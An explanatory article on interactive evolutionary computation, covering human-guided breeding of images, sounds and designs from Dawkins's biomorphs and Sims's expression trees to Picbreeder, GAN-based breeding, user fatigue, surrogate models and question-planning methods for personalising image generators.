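# Interactive evolution guided by human preference, and the judging of machine creativity by crowd vote

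## What interactive evolution is and where it came from

Interactive evolution is a way of searching for good images, sounds, designs or texts in which people, rather than a formula, decide which candidates survive and breed. A computer makes a batch of variants, someone picks the ones they like, and the computer builds the next batch by altering and combining those. Researchers also call it interactive evolutionary computation. Since the 1980s they have applied it mostly to things that are hard to specify in advance but easy for most people to judge. The choices people make in this process are much like the votes crowds now cast to rank machine-made pictures and stories.

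### Evolutionary search in miniature

Interactive evolution is a variant of ordinary evolutionary search. A toy exercise called the one-max problem shows how the ordinary kind works. The task is to find a string of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible. The search starts with a population of four candidates, each a random string of eight digits: 01000010, 11010110, 00001000 and 00111011. A formula counts the 1s in each, giving 2, 5, 1 and 5. Each count is that candidate's fitness, the score or choice that decides which candidates produce the next generation.

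Selection keeps the two strings that scored 5 and discards the others. Crossover then splices the survivors. Joining the first four digits of 11010110 to the last four of 00111011 gives 11011011, which has six 1s, one more than either parent. Splicing them the other way round gives 00110110, which has only four, so crossover can also lower the score. Mutation changes occasional digits at random. If it flips the third digit of the better child, the string becomes 11111011 and scores 7. Once the program has bred enough children to refill the population, one generation is over and the scoring starts again.

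In one-max, the formula scores the string itself. Usually, though, the string is a code for something else. A candidate's stored code is called its genotype, and the image, sound or text that the code produces is called its phenotype. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, observes that selection works on phenotypes and is generally not random, while variation works on genotypes and is usually random.

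A person's preferences can replace the formula, while mutation and crossover work as before. Pallez, Collard and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC*, used an interactive version of one-max that other researchers had devised. Each string has 24 digits, eight each for the amounts of red, green and blue, and the screen shows eight strings at a time as patches of colour. A string of 24 ones is white, so a user who keeps preferring the brighter patches pushes the population towards all ones without seeing any digits. In their demonstration run, the patches were getting visibly brighter within nine generations.

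Even here, judging by eye does not quite match the formula, so a user who chooses well is solving a related but different problem. The formula counts all digits equally, whereas the first digit of the red group is worth 128 steps of brightness and the last is worth one. In 4,000 samples, Pallez and colleagues found that a colour's brightness and its count of 1s had a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.59.

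### When a person is worth the trouble

In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, Takagi (2001) distinguishes systems whose performance can be measured numerically, such as automatic controllers, from systems whose output someone has to see or hear to judge. The older approach to the second kind was to build a model of human judgement and optimise against it, but Takagi doubts that anyone can model a personal preference perfectly. Interactive evolution instead has a person judge the output directly and treats that person as a black box. The user compares what is on the screen with a target in mind, and the computer searches among the genotypes for something closer to that target.

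Hearing aids are a clear case, because only the wearer can hear how the device sounds to them. Police sketches are another. The system used in Fukuoka when Takagi wrote built a suspect's face from parts of photographs of fifty people, so it relied on witnesses remembering features such as the nose and eyebrows separately, which few do. Interactive versions show the witness whole faces and ask only for a judgment of overall likeness.

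Takagi reports an experiment in which subjects adjusted three lights, either by hand or by interactive evolution, to give a computer-generated woman a particular look, such as that of a villainess making her debut. People with little or no training in lighting did better with evolution, but experienced designers gained no significant benefit from it. The designers knew what they wanted and could produce it directly, while amateurs working by hand relied on trial and error. The method therefore seems to suit people who can tell good from bad in a field but cannot yet produce good work themselves. Sims adds that the computer must show new candidates quickly enough that choosing among random ones works better than careful adjustment by hand.

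Human ratings are a poor measure of fitness. *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Pei and Takagi, 2018) describes them as relative, discrete and noisy. They are relative because a user rates each candidate against the others in view, discrete because the user typically has only five or seven grades to choose from (or two in the simplest version, pick or leave), and noisy because people change their minds.

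There is seldom a single best answer either. If a user cannot tell two outputs apart, they count as equally good, so Takagi treats the goal as an area in the space of possible designs. This may suit a car maker who wants several new models that resemble one another, but not a detective who is looking for one face.

People are also slow to judge candidates, so populations have to be small. Automatic searches commonly use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, whereas Sims used 20 to 40 and let one or two breed. Takagi puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations because users get tired.

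### Biomorphs, equations and museum visitors

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first such program for *The Blind Watchmaker*, his 1986 book on natural selection, to show that selection can build complicated forms if each round begins from the winners of the last. He describes the program in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*. Nine numbers, the genes, controlled a procedure that drew a branching tree. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, each with small changes to its genes. The user clicked on one, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen offspring of its own. Dawkins called the figures biomorphs, and after enough generations some of them looked like insects or flowers.

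Dawkins later enlarged the set to sixteen genes, adding some for symmetry and for bodies built of repeated segments, which greatly widened the range of creatures he could breed. The range was still limited because selection can only reach forms that the genotype can describe, however discerning the user is.

Bullock (2006) points out in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that the program has an obvious flaw as a picture of nature, because biological selection is not aesthetic. Aesthetic selection was what attracted artists to it. Bullock, who wrote his own version as a teenager, describes a cottage industry of programmers recoding and extending the biomorphs. The artist William Latham and his collaborator Stephen Todd soon applied the same idea to computer sculpture.

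Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, addressed the problem of the limited genotype. His evolved plants still used a fixed list of 21 numbers, but for images he made the genotype a mathematical expression that computes a colour for every point on the screen from its coordinates. A mutation could change a number in the expression, turn an absolute value into a cosine, or wrap the whole expression in a new function. Expressions could therefore grow longer, which expanded the range of possible images. Interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Some came from expressions five or six lines long, which a user could breed in several minutes. Sims remarks that users generally stopped trying to understand why an expression produced a particular image.

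Sims then moved the process into museums. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes an arc of sixteen screens, each with a sensor on the floor in front of it. Visitors stood before the images they preferred, and offspring of those images replaced the rest. The installation was shown at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, in Linz and in Los Angeles. A successor, described in *Galápagos* (Sims, 1997), used twelve computers and animated creatures, and stayed at a media museum in Tokyo until 2000. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), which describes a website where users continue evolving one another's images, places the two exhibits among the first installations in which several people jointly guided the same evolutionary process.

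By the time of Takagi's survey, the method had spread well beyond art. Graphics and animation still had the most papers, with 42, but there were also 29 on industrial design, 20 on retrieving images and music from databases, 17 on music, 16 on generating faces and 14 on fitting hearing aids. A program called GenJam improvised jazz while a listener tapped one key for good and another for bad. Doctors' visual judgments guided the design of filters for medical scans. One project tried to adjust the control rules of an arm-wrestling robot so that its arm would feel human to an opponent. In another, a marketing expert picked out the more plausible rules that a program had drawn from 2,300 questionnaires about oral-care products. Takagi traces this variety to two groups of researchers, one that came out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, and one that wanted engineering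 to take account of human perception. The literature kept growing, and Pei and Takagi's keyword search of a large index of scientific papers found 1,267 from 1980 to 2017.

### What choosing a favourite has to do with creativity

Researchers commonly call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. It can be new to its maker or new to everyone. What makes it valuable depends on the kind of product. A melody may be valued for being moving, a chair for being comfortable, and a proof for being correct. The definition requires both newness and value because a random pattern of dots can be new but worthless, and a faithful copy of a fine painting can be valuable without being new.

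Sims's visitors answered a different question, which was mainly about what they liked. The Los Angeles Times' *Puttin' on a Natural Interface* (1995) describes running to "the one you like best" at the Los Angeles showing. At a later showing of *Galápagos* near Boston, visitors were told to step in front of the creature they found "most intriguing or aesthetically satisfying", according to the DeCordova Museum's *Decordova Exhibit* (1999). Liking something may be some evidence of its value to that visitor at the time. "Intriguing" is closer to newness, but the "or" meant that visitors could choose on aesthetics alone. Someone looking at twelve creatures also couldn't tell whether the previous week's visitors had bred much the same ones.

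In an essay for the 1993 exhibit, Sims took up the separate question of whether the person choosing is being creative. He notes that five choices among sixteen images allow 16⁵ = 1,048,576 different paths, and that users with different tastes usually end up with quite different results. He compares the process to an artist who experiments at random and throws most of the results away. The number of paths gives users real choice, but it doesn't establish whether the image at the end of any given path is new to anyone else, or any good.

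Bullock divides artistic creativity into a generative part, making and altering the work, and a selective part, deciding whether an alteration has improved it. With biomorphs, the computer generates blindly and the artist only selects. Bullock wonders whether this is painting or closer to breeding livestock. He also sees a resemblance to Jackson Pollock, who splashed paint spontaneously and then carefully edited, cropped or rejected the results. If selecting is part of making the work, then the person who selected has helped to make it and is an awkward choice as a judge of its quality.

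### Steering and grading

This field uses human judgement in two ways, steering and grading, and the same action can serve as either. Steering affects a search while it is running, because the candidate the user picks determines what appears next. Grading assesses a finished work and does not change it.

One experiment in Takagi's survey separates guiding the search from judging the result. The researchers distorted recorded speech by suppressing its low frequencies, then used interactive evolution to tune the eight coefficients of a filter meant to repair it. Users steered the search by rating the quality of the filtered speech. In later listening tests, both the users and other people found the repaired speech significantly better than the distorted version. The other people's judgment carries more weight, since the users might have fitted the filter to their own ears. The test was an easy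 one, though, because it compared the repaired speech only with the distorted version, not with speech repaired by an engineer's filter.

Interactive evolution can work even when users choose carelessly. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which the fluctuations had little effect on the search. A user can often make up for a bad choice in the next generation, and each choice only has to sort the few candidates on the screen. Because the ratings are relative to those candidates, they are not a record of quality. A user may give an image four out of five in the second generation but reject it in the fifteenth, when the other images are better. A grade meant to measure quality has to hold up across runs and judges, and no later generation can correct it. Takagi therefore asks researchers to test their results, including art, with separate listening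 or viewing trials and proper statistics.

In practice, people come to treat choices meant to guide evolution as grades. The computer behind *Genetic Images* stored images that visitors had chosen several times, so that later visitors could breed from them. The store was a sensible list of starting points, but it would have been misleading as a list of the best images, because each choice meant only that somebody had preferred that image to the others on the screens at that moment, and the others were different every time. Public leaderboards for AI systems, where visitors pick the better of two outputs, treat such choices as grades from the start.

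## How one person's choices steer the search

How far a person can steer an evolutionary search depends on how much their choices convey and on what the genotype can describe.

### One generation, step by step

On the Picbreeder website, a user sees 15 images at a time, selects one to 14 of them as parents and presses a button marked "Evolve".

*Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations* (Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum, 2018) describes a simple way to fill the next screen. The program keeps the images the user selected, which are the parents, and makes a child for each empty place. For each child, it either copies one parent or crosses two, then mutates the result. A user who selects three of 15 images therefore sees those three again with 12 new ones. Many systems also have a slider for the amount of mutation, so the user can make large changes early and small ones later.

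Copying the parents unchanged into the next generation protects the user's best finds. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for breeding pictures of shoes and faces that mutated even the selected images, so users sometimes lost their best one. The two most common requests from people who tried it were for a way to keep favourites and a button for a fresh batch of random candidates. The program already added two random images to each generation of 20, so that new features kept appearing after the user had narrowed the population.

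Crossover lets users choose an image for a single feature. Someone breeding a face can select one candidate for its hair and another for its jaw, and hope that a child combines them. More than half of Bontrager and colleagues' 16 volunteers selected images this way, while about a quarter chose whatever looked most like their target overall.

### Scoring, ranking and picking

In *Interactive Genetic Algorithms for User Interface Layouts*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues list three ways a user can judge candidates: scoring each one, ranking them, or picking the best. Scores indicate how much better one candidate is than another. A ranking gives only the order, and picking the best shows only that the user preferred the chosen candidates to the rest.

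The information in each kind of answer can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from *n* possibilities conveys at most log₂(*n*) bits. For a screen of 15 images, the limits are as follows.

| What the user does | Possible answers | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one image | 15 | 3.9 bits |
| Picks any number from 1 to 14 | 32,766 | 15 bits |
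| Scores each image from 1 to 5 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | 35 bits |
| Ranks all 15 | about 1.3 × 10¹² | 40 bits |

Ranking conveys the most information in theory, but it also takes the most work. Ranking 15 images by comparing them two at a time generally takes 40 comparisons or more, while picking a favourite can take one glance. Scoring requires a separate decision about every image, including the ones the user doesn't care about, and a user who can't really tell a three from a four adds noise to the extra information that scores provide.

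Picking images doesn't record which of them the user liked most, so Bontrager and colleagues' program treated all the chosen images as equally good parents.

Quiroz and colleagues tried a compromise for designing the control panel of a naval combat game. The user saw nine panels from a larger population and picked the best and the worst, a choice that conveys at most 6.2 bits. The program then scored all the other panels, including those not shown, by how much their colours and layout resembled the best panel and differed from the worst. It gave equal weight to a formula for how well each panel followed design guidelines, such as strong contrast between the buttons and the background.

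Most of these scores are guesses, and they are useful only if panels with similar genotypes appeal to the user about equally. Quiroz and colleagues warn that their similarity measure might fail in other fields, and only three people tested the system. A surrogate model makes the same kind of guess in a more elaborate way, by learning to predict the user's judgement.

### What twenty choices can specify

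Suppose a user picks one image out of 15 in each of 20 generations. The choices convey at most about 78 bits (20 × log₂(15)), enough to distinguish about 3 × 10²³ (15²⁰) outcomes.

That is tiny compared with the number of possible pictures. The artist Jon McCormack, whom Secretan and colleagues cite, calculated that a grid of 500 by 400 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can show about 9.5 × 10^1,444,943 different images. Specifying one takes 200,000 × 24 = 4.8 million bits, or more than 1.2 million picks from screens of 15. Having the person rank all 15 pictures in each of the 20 generations would barely help, since it would convey only about 800 bits.

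The figure of 4.8 million overstates the problem somewhat, because a user would be just as happy with any of a vast number of nearly identical pictures. But hardly any of the possible images are close to something a person would want. When Secretan and colleagues coloured each pixel at random, the results had no meaningful structure.

A user can reach an interesting image in 20 choices only if the encoding, the set of rules that turns a genotype into a phenotype, already excludes nearly all noise. Chance also contributes, since random mutations add details that the user merely accepts. The 78 bits in the user's choices therefore limit how much of the image the user determined, but the image can be far more intricate than 78 bits could specify.

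### Expression trees

Sims encoded images as mathematical expressions, which could include arithmetic, sines and cosines, noise generators, blurs, distortions and fractals. The expression *x* by itself produces a smooth gradient across the screen, and applying functions to it turns the gradient into other patterns. Researchers call such an expression a tree because each function branches into its arguments, which can be functions with their own arguments.

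The program mutates a tree by giving every function and number in it a chance to change. It can replace a branch with a new random expression, copy a branch to another part of the tree, or remove a function and keep only its argument, so that *x* × 0.3 becomes *x*. Sims reduced the chance of mutation at each point as trees got longer, because otherwise the children of a complicated image would have looked nothing like it. He also recommended making trees slightly more likely to shrink than to grow, so that long expressions would build up mainly because users preferred their images.

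Sims had two methods of mating trees. Suppose the parents are |*x*| · (*x* mod *y*) and (*y*/*x*) · (−0.7*x*), where "mod" means the remainder after division. The first method copies whatever the parents share and takes either parent's version wherever they differ. These parents share the multiplication and differ on both sides of it, so there are four possible children, two of which are identical to the parents. The second method replaces any branch of one parent with any branch of the other. It can produce 61 different children from the same pair, so it explores more widely but is less likely to preserve what the user liked.

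The choice of functions strongly affects what users find. If the set includes a noise generator or a blur, a short expression can produce rich textures. Secretan and colleagues accept that such functions can produce appealing pictures, but argue that they also limit the range of images a search is likely to reach. Sims's program narrowed the range further by discarding, before the user saw them, expressions that took too long to compute.

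### Pattern-producing networks

Picbreeder instead uses compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which also calculate the colour of one point at a time. A CPPN's inputs are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image. These values travel along weighted connections to nodes. Each node adds up its inputs, applies a function to the total and passes the result on. The network outputs the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Brightness alone determines the outline of the image, so a user can evolve the shape and the colouring separately.

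Picbreeder's nodes use five functions: sine, cosine, the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the S-shaped sigmoid curve, and the identity, which leaves a number unchanged. Secretan and colleagues chose them because they produce regularities common in nature. If the brightness of a point is e^(−*x*²), a Gaussian, then brightness is the same at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right without any extra genes. A mutation that widens the curve changes both halves together. A sine gives repeated stripes, and adding another function to it makes each stripe slightly different from the last. A few nodes can therefore produce symmetry and repetition with variation, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance pixel by pixel.

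The networks grow through an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* introduced it for automatic searches, such as learning to balance poles on a moving cart. Evolution starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations can then change a weight, connect two existing nodes, or insert a new node into an existing connection. When a node is inserted, the program switches off the old connection. It gives the link into the new node a weight of 1 and the link out of it the old connection's weight, which keeps the initial disturbance small. In a CPPN, though, the new node gets a randomly chosen function, and a sine in the middle of a smooth gradient can still change the picture a good deal.

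Crossover is harder with networks than with strings of digits, because two networks can contain the same parts in a different order. If one parent's parts are A, B, C and the other's are C, B, A, a simple splice can produce C, B, C and lose A. NEAT avoids this by giving every new gene a serial number, which its descendants inherit. When two networks mate, the program lines up the genes with matching numbers and takes each from either parent at random. It takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent, or at random if the parents are equally fit. When a user simply picks two images, the program has no basis for rating either one fitter.

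In automatic searches, NEAT also groups similar networks into species, so that each network competes mainly with others in its own species. A new node usually makes a network worse at first, and the network needs several generations of adjustment before the node becomes useful. Allowing that time requires many evaluations. Stanley and Miikkulainen's program evaluated 4,755 networks on average before it evolved one that could compute "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. By comparison, a person who looks at 15 images per generation for 20 generations sees 300 images.

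Secretan and colleagues ran a control to see what CPPNs produce without human taste. They evolved the networks with randomly selected parents for about as many generations as Picbreeder's images had taken. The results clearly had more structure than randomly coloured pixels, but none were recognisable. The structure therefore came from the encoding, and users' choices turned some of it into faces and landscapes. The evidence is a panel of examples that the researchers judged themselves, so we can't tell from it how often a recognisable image might turn up by luck.

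Small changes to the encoding can allow new kinds of output. Tweraser and colleagues added time as another input, so that the same network drew a slightly different picture every twenty-fourth of a second. Selection alone could not have produced movement from the original network, because none of its inputs changed over time. With the new input, users could breed animations using the same loop as before. In a study, 40 participants found the animations more complex than the still versions and more enjoyable to evolve.

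### Breeding inside a trained generator

Expression trees and CPPNs contain no information about what a shoe or a face looks like. Bontrager and colleagues got that information from photographs by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), then a leading method for producing realistic images. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained in turns. The generator converts a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

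After training, the generator stays fixed and the latent vector serves as the genotype. Bontrager and colleagues' vectors had just 20 numbers. The program crossed two parents by taking each number from one or the other at random. It mutated a vector by adding random amounts, and the user set their typical size with a slider. Similar vectors tend to give similar images, and a vector midway between two others often gives an image with qualities of both, so breeding works roughly as a user would expect.

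Here, a person's choices can supply much more of the information the search needs. Picking one of 20 images in each of ten generations conveys at most 43 bits, or about two bits for each number in the vector. That is enough, in principle, to place every number in the right quarter of its range.

Bontrager and colleagues asked each volunteer to recreate a picture of a shoe and a picture of a face, using at least ten generations for each. The volunteers rated their own success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many found their shoe within a few generations, whereas the faces were generally still improving near the end. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the target shoes came from the generator itself, while the target faces were photographs that the volunteers chose. The generator could therefore produce every target shoe, but it may have been unable to produce some of the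 faces. The study also had no group using expression trees or CPPNs, so we can't tell how much the trained generator helped.

A trained generator severely restricts which images a user can reach. Someone using the shoe generator will never breed a landscape, however many generations they run. Crossover and mutation also tend to produce vectors unlike those used to train the generator, and Bontrager and colleagues think this is why images developed more visual flaws the longer people evolved them.

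Generators trained on more varied pictures allow a wider search. In *Ganbreeder.app*, Simon (2018) applied the idea to BigGAN, a large generator trained on photographs of many kinds of things. Visitors to his website bred images, mixed them with others and shared the results by link. Simon named the site after Picbreeder and described GANs as simply its engine.

### Fitting emotional speech to a listener

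Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, reduced the genotype to two numbers. Some speech synthesisers control emotion through arousal, roughly how excited a voice sounds, and valence, how positive it sounds. Sadness, for example, is a point with low values of both. These systems normally use the same point for everyone, even though people differ in what sounds sad to them. Zhou and colleagues let each listener search for the point that sounded right to them.

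They first trained a synthesiser on nine hours of emotional American English speech in female voices, and then left it unchanged. For each target emotion, the program spoke a sentence using several different pairs of values, and the listener selected the versions that best matched the emotion. The program kept the selected pairs and bred each new one by the formula

*e* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + Δ

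Here the *p*s are the selected pairs and the *w*s are random weights that add up to 1, so each child starts as a blend of all its parents. Δ is a random shift applied separately to arousal and valence. Its maximum size started at 0.20 and fell by 10% each round, with a floor of 0.05. Listeners typically finished within three rounds, mainly because there were only two numbers to find. The maximum was still about 0.16 by then, so the narrowing had little time to make a difference.

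Thirty people took part, ten each from Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese backgrounds. They tuned seven emotions, using three sentences for each. In a later blind test, fifteen of them compared speech made with their own settings to speech made with average values from the American recordings. They preferred their own settings 76% of the time.

This is good evidence that people prefer the settings they fitted to the American averages, but weaker evidence that each person needs individual settings, because they might have been just as happy with the average for their own culture. Zhou and colleagues tested those cultural averages on 15 new listeners, who preferred them to the American values 64.8% of the time for the Chinese settings, 69.8% for the Indonesian and 65.6% for the Japanese. The lower percentages suggest that individual fitting adds something, but they come from different people,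 and no one compared their own settings directly with their culture's average. The American values also may not represent American taste well, since a speech-analysis program estimated them from the recordings.

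## Why people tire, and how systems ask them less

Most searches need many more judgements than Zhou and colleagues' three rounds required, and people soon tire of making them. An automatic search can make up for a small population by running longer, or for a short run by using a larger population. A search guided by one person can do neither, because both give that person more to judge.

Sounds and films are more tiring to judge than pictures. Takagi points out that a user can compare pictures side by side but has to play sounds one after another and compare each with the others from memory. Twenty clips of five seconds each take 100 seconds to hear once, so 20 generations would take about 33 minutes without replays.

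People's judgements also change during a session. The user's target can change, as when someone looking for a cheerful face decides they want a calm one. Even if it doesn't, their sense of how close a candidate comes to it can vary. A researcher can check for both by showing a candidate again later and comparing the two ratings. Averaging repeated ratings tends to cancel out random variation, but it doesn't help when the target has changed, because the older ratings measure closeness to the old target.

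Because people tire and don't always score the same thing the same way, Pei and Takagi advise researchers to develop new methods on an artificial user. Their artificial user is a formula with a few broad peaks, and the program rounds its scores to a handful of grades. Researchers can run it thousands of times, but since it doesn't tire, it can't show whether a method makes the task less tiring. Takagi describes one method that fitted a smooth curve to the scores so far and added the curve's peak to the population. The method sped up searches on test formulas, especially in the early generations, but it didn't significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

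### Making each judgement easier

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to ask users for less precise scores. On a 100-point scale, a user may struggle to decide whether an image deserves 62 or 63, although nobody can reliably tell the difference. In tests that Takagi reports, coarser scales, such as five or seven grades, were significantly less tiring. Coarse scores add error, but in simulations this slowed the search significantly only after tens or hundreds of generations, long after a real user would have stopped.

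Another option is a knockout tournament, in which the user repeatedly picks the better of two candidates. Eight candidates need only seven comparisons, whereas ranking all eight can take 16 or more. The tournament identifies the winner but gives little information about how the others rank, because the second-best candidate may have lost to the winner in the first round. If A beat B and B beat C, a program can rank A above C without asking, provided the user's choices are that consistent.

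Small changes to the interface helped people judge sounds. In one set of speech experiments, using the same recording throughout made candidates easy to compare but bored the listeners. Giving each candidate a different recording made comparison hard. Changing the recording once per generation worked significantly better than either. Listeners also did better when the program marked the best candidate so far and let them replay it.

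One program for making police-style portraits let users lock a feature they already liked, such as the nose, so that mutation and crossover did not change it. Each step took 30% longer, but the whole search was faster and the final faces were significantly closer to the target.

### Predicting one person's scores

A surrogate model uses the genotypes a person has scored to estimate scores for new ones. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem tried this in the early 1990s, hoping to simulate a user's preferences well enough to automate the evolution of images.

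The simplest surrogates give similar candidates similar scores, as Quiroz and colleagues' program does. Takagi describes a program that estimated scores for 200 candidates from their distances to those the user had rated, and showed the user only the ten with the highest estimates. The program could therefore search a population of 200 while the user did only as much work as with a population of ten.

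Distance is a crude guide because it usually treats every gene as equally important. The eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes much more than the hair and nose do, so two faces can have similar genotypes and still look very different to the user. A neural network can learn which genes matter, but it needs many examples. Someone who rates 20 candidates in each of ten generations provides 200 examples, and by then the session may be nearly over.

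Pei and Takagi suggest starting with a model trained for an earlier user. The program keeps several such models and compares their predictions with the new user's first few ratings. It uses the closest match until it has enough data to train a model of the new user. This should work well for people with common tastes but badly for someone unlike any previous user. Models trained on whole populations rely much more heavily on other people's preferences.

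Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested ways to predict users' scores for designs of a vibrating part in a micromachine. One was a fuzzy system, a set of rules that can be partly true. With only four rules, it predicted users' scores correctly 77% of the time on average, which the researchers equate to a 51% reduction in human effort. That accuracy should be compared with how often users would have repeated their own scores. If they would have repeated them only 80% of the time, the predictor had little room to improve.

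The researchers also trained four standard machine-learning classifiers. These did well in validation tests but were less accurate on the user test data, because people scored the designs in very different ways. The borrowing scheme could have the same problem, since a model that fits the people it learned from can still mispredict a new person's scores.

Some programs arranged candidates on the screen in order of predicted score, so that people would only have to compare neighbours. The predictions were accurate in simulation, but Takagi reports that the arrangement didn't significantly reduce fatigue in a test with people, who still had just as many candidates to judge.

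### When the search finds the model's mistakes

A surrogate saves more effort the longer it runs without the user, but its errors then have more influence. The program keeps the candidates with the highest predicted scores, so it tends to keep those the surrogate overrates as well as those that are good.

If the true appeal of candidates follows a bell curve, and a model's errors in predicting it are independent of appeal and have the same spread, the effect can be calculated. Measured in standard deviations of true appeal, the candidate with the highest prediction out of ten has an average predicted score of 2.2, of which 1.1 is true appeal and 1.1 is error. For the highest out of 200, the average prediction is 3.9, of which 1.9 is true appeal and 1.9 is error, after rounding. The larger search finds a better candidate on average, but the model also overrates it by more.

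Evolution can amplify the errors of a model that stands in for the user, because it breeds from the images the model wrongly favours. Suppose a user's first three favourites happened to have dark backgrounds, and the model learned to reward darkness. After several generations without the user, nearly every image could be dark. The search would then be far from anything the user rated, where the model has the least evidence.

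The program that showed the best ten of 200 candidates limited this problem, because the user could reject the model's mistakes in every generation. Pei and Takagi also describe a system in which the user rates the early generations and the model then takes over with a larger population. This saves the user much more effort, but nobody corrects the model after it takes over. Pei and Takagi list finding and reducing the differences between a model and its user as an open research problem.

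### Choosing what to ask

A model of the user can also help choose the next question. If it predicts a 90% chance that the user will prefer the left of two images, the answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average, whereas an even chance gives one bit. An even chance doesn't guarantee a useful question, though, because the model would also predict one for two nearly identical images, and the answer would reveal nothing about the user's taste.

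Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses such comparisons to find a person's favourite setting. The program estimates how much the user likes each possible setting and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose someone is adjusting the brightness of a photograph and prefers 70 to 30. The program raises its estimates for settings near 70, lowers them near 30, and reduces the uncertainty of both. It might then compare 70 with 90, because its estimate for 90 is still uncertain and the user could well prefer it. It avoids settings that are almost certainly mediocre.

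The method relies on the user liking similar settings about equally and keeping the same taste throughout. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* that designers have used it for photography and typography, but that it typically needs a fixed set of numerical controls. It is harder to apply to an open request such as "an app icon for hiking".

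#### Planning the questions in advance

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for learning a person's taste in style from as few choices as possible. The program builds prompts for an image generator from six parts: a subject, an ambience, a style, a composition, the lighting and a detail. CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, converts each prompt into 768 numbers. The program represents the user's taste as 768 weights, one for each number, and calculates a prompt's appeal by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

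For a choice between prompts *a* and *b*, the probability that the user picks *a* is

*p* = e^(θ·φₐ) / (e^(θ·φₐ) + e^(θ·φ_b))

If taste had only one weight, the information that the choice provides about it would be

*p*(1 − *p*)(φₐ − φ_b)²

The first part, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when both answers are equally likely. The second is large when the prompts differ a lot and zero when they are identical, which rules out asking people to compare two identical images.

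The actual program offers four prompts at a time and applies the same principle to all 768 weights. Because *p* depends on the user's taste, which isn't known in advance, the program treats all four options as equally likely. It can then plan the whole questionnaire before the user answers anything. The planning takes about ten minutes on one powerful graphics processor. Schacht and colleagues also describe a version that revises the plan after each batch of answers.

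They tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which received a description of a style and chose the best match from each set of four images. After 50 rounds of six choices each, the learned weights predicted 60.4% of its choices in further rounds, compared with 51.1% for weights learned from randomly chosen questions and 25% for guessing. Accuracy with planned questions was already about 60% after ten rounds, so 60 planned choices did better than 300 random ones. The other 240 planned choices barely improved accuracy, which suggests that the model of taste had reached its limit.

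Results varied widely between styles. Planned questions raised accuracy from 52.8% to 81.1% for cyberpunk but lowered it from 67.8% to 45.0% for forest scenes, and also lowered it for landscapes and film noir. The comparison may also favour planned questions, because Schacht and colleagues apparently tested each set of weights on questions chosen in the same way as its training questions. If the planned questions offered more distinct options, their answers may have been easier to predict. A separate test avoided this problem by having both methods predict preferences between prompts made from phrases that neither had used in training. The test used a formula to simulate the user, and planned questions again gave lower error.

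Both tests used simulated users with fixed tastes, so they could not measure fatigue or changes of mind. The human evidence is a set of sample pictures from a preliminary trial with a participant who liked forests and greenery.

#### Asking about one feature at a time

Wen and colleagues' program starts from a short prompt and asks about details the user left out. A language model lists the missing features and suggests a few options for each. It also writes several complete descriptions of what the user might have in mind, and the program uses these to estimate the probability *p* of each option. It then scores each possible question as

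importance × (−Σ *p* log *p*)

The part in brackets is the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the descriptions split evenly between four kinds of lighting, which gives an entropy of two bits, and evenly between two main subjects, which gives one bit. If lighting has an importance of 0.2 and the subject 0.8, lighting scores 0.4 and the subject 0.8, so the program asks about the subject. It shows one sample image per option, keeping the other settings fixed, and the user clicks one. The program adds each answer to a list of requirements, which the user can edit before the program turns it into a prompt.

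In a study with 128 people, half answered this program's questions and half wrote their own prompts. Everyone chose their own idea for a task such as a logo, a poster or a room, and had up to 15 minutes. People who answered questions generated 4.88 images on average, 39.5% fewer than the 8.06 generated by those who wrote prompts. They also rated how well the results matched their intentions 19.8% higher.

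They didn't make fewer decisions, though. The 64 people in the question group answered 676 questions, or about 10.6 each, on top of generating images. Clicking on a picture is probably easier than rewriting a prompt, but the two groups reported no significant difference in workload. On average, participants found only 53% of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip or undo them. The program also had to generate sample images for every question, so the 39.5% figure doesn't measure a reduction in computing.

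A test with simulated users suggests that asking questions mattered more than choosing them by formula. On professional design tasks, images made from the original prompts had a similarity of 0.471 to the reference images. This rose to 0.596 when a language model chose questions without the formula, and to 0.613 with the formula. The difference of 0.017 between the two methods is much smaller than the margins of error of about 0.14. The human study had no group that answered questions chosen without the formula, so it can't show how much the formula helped.

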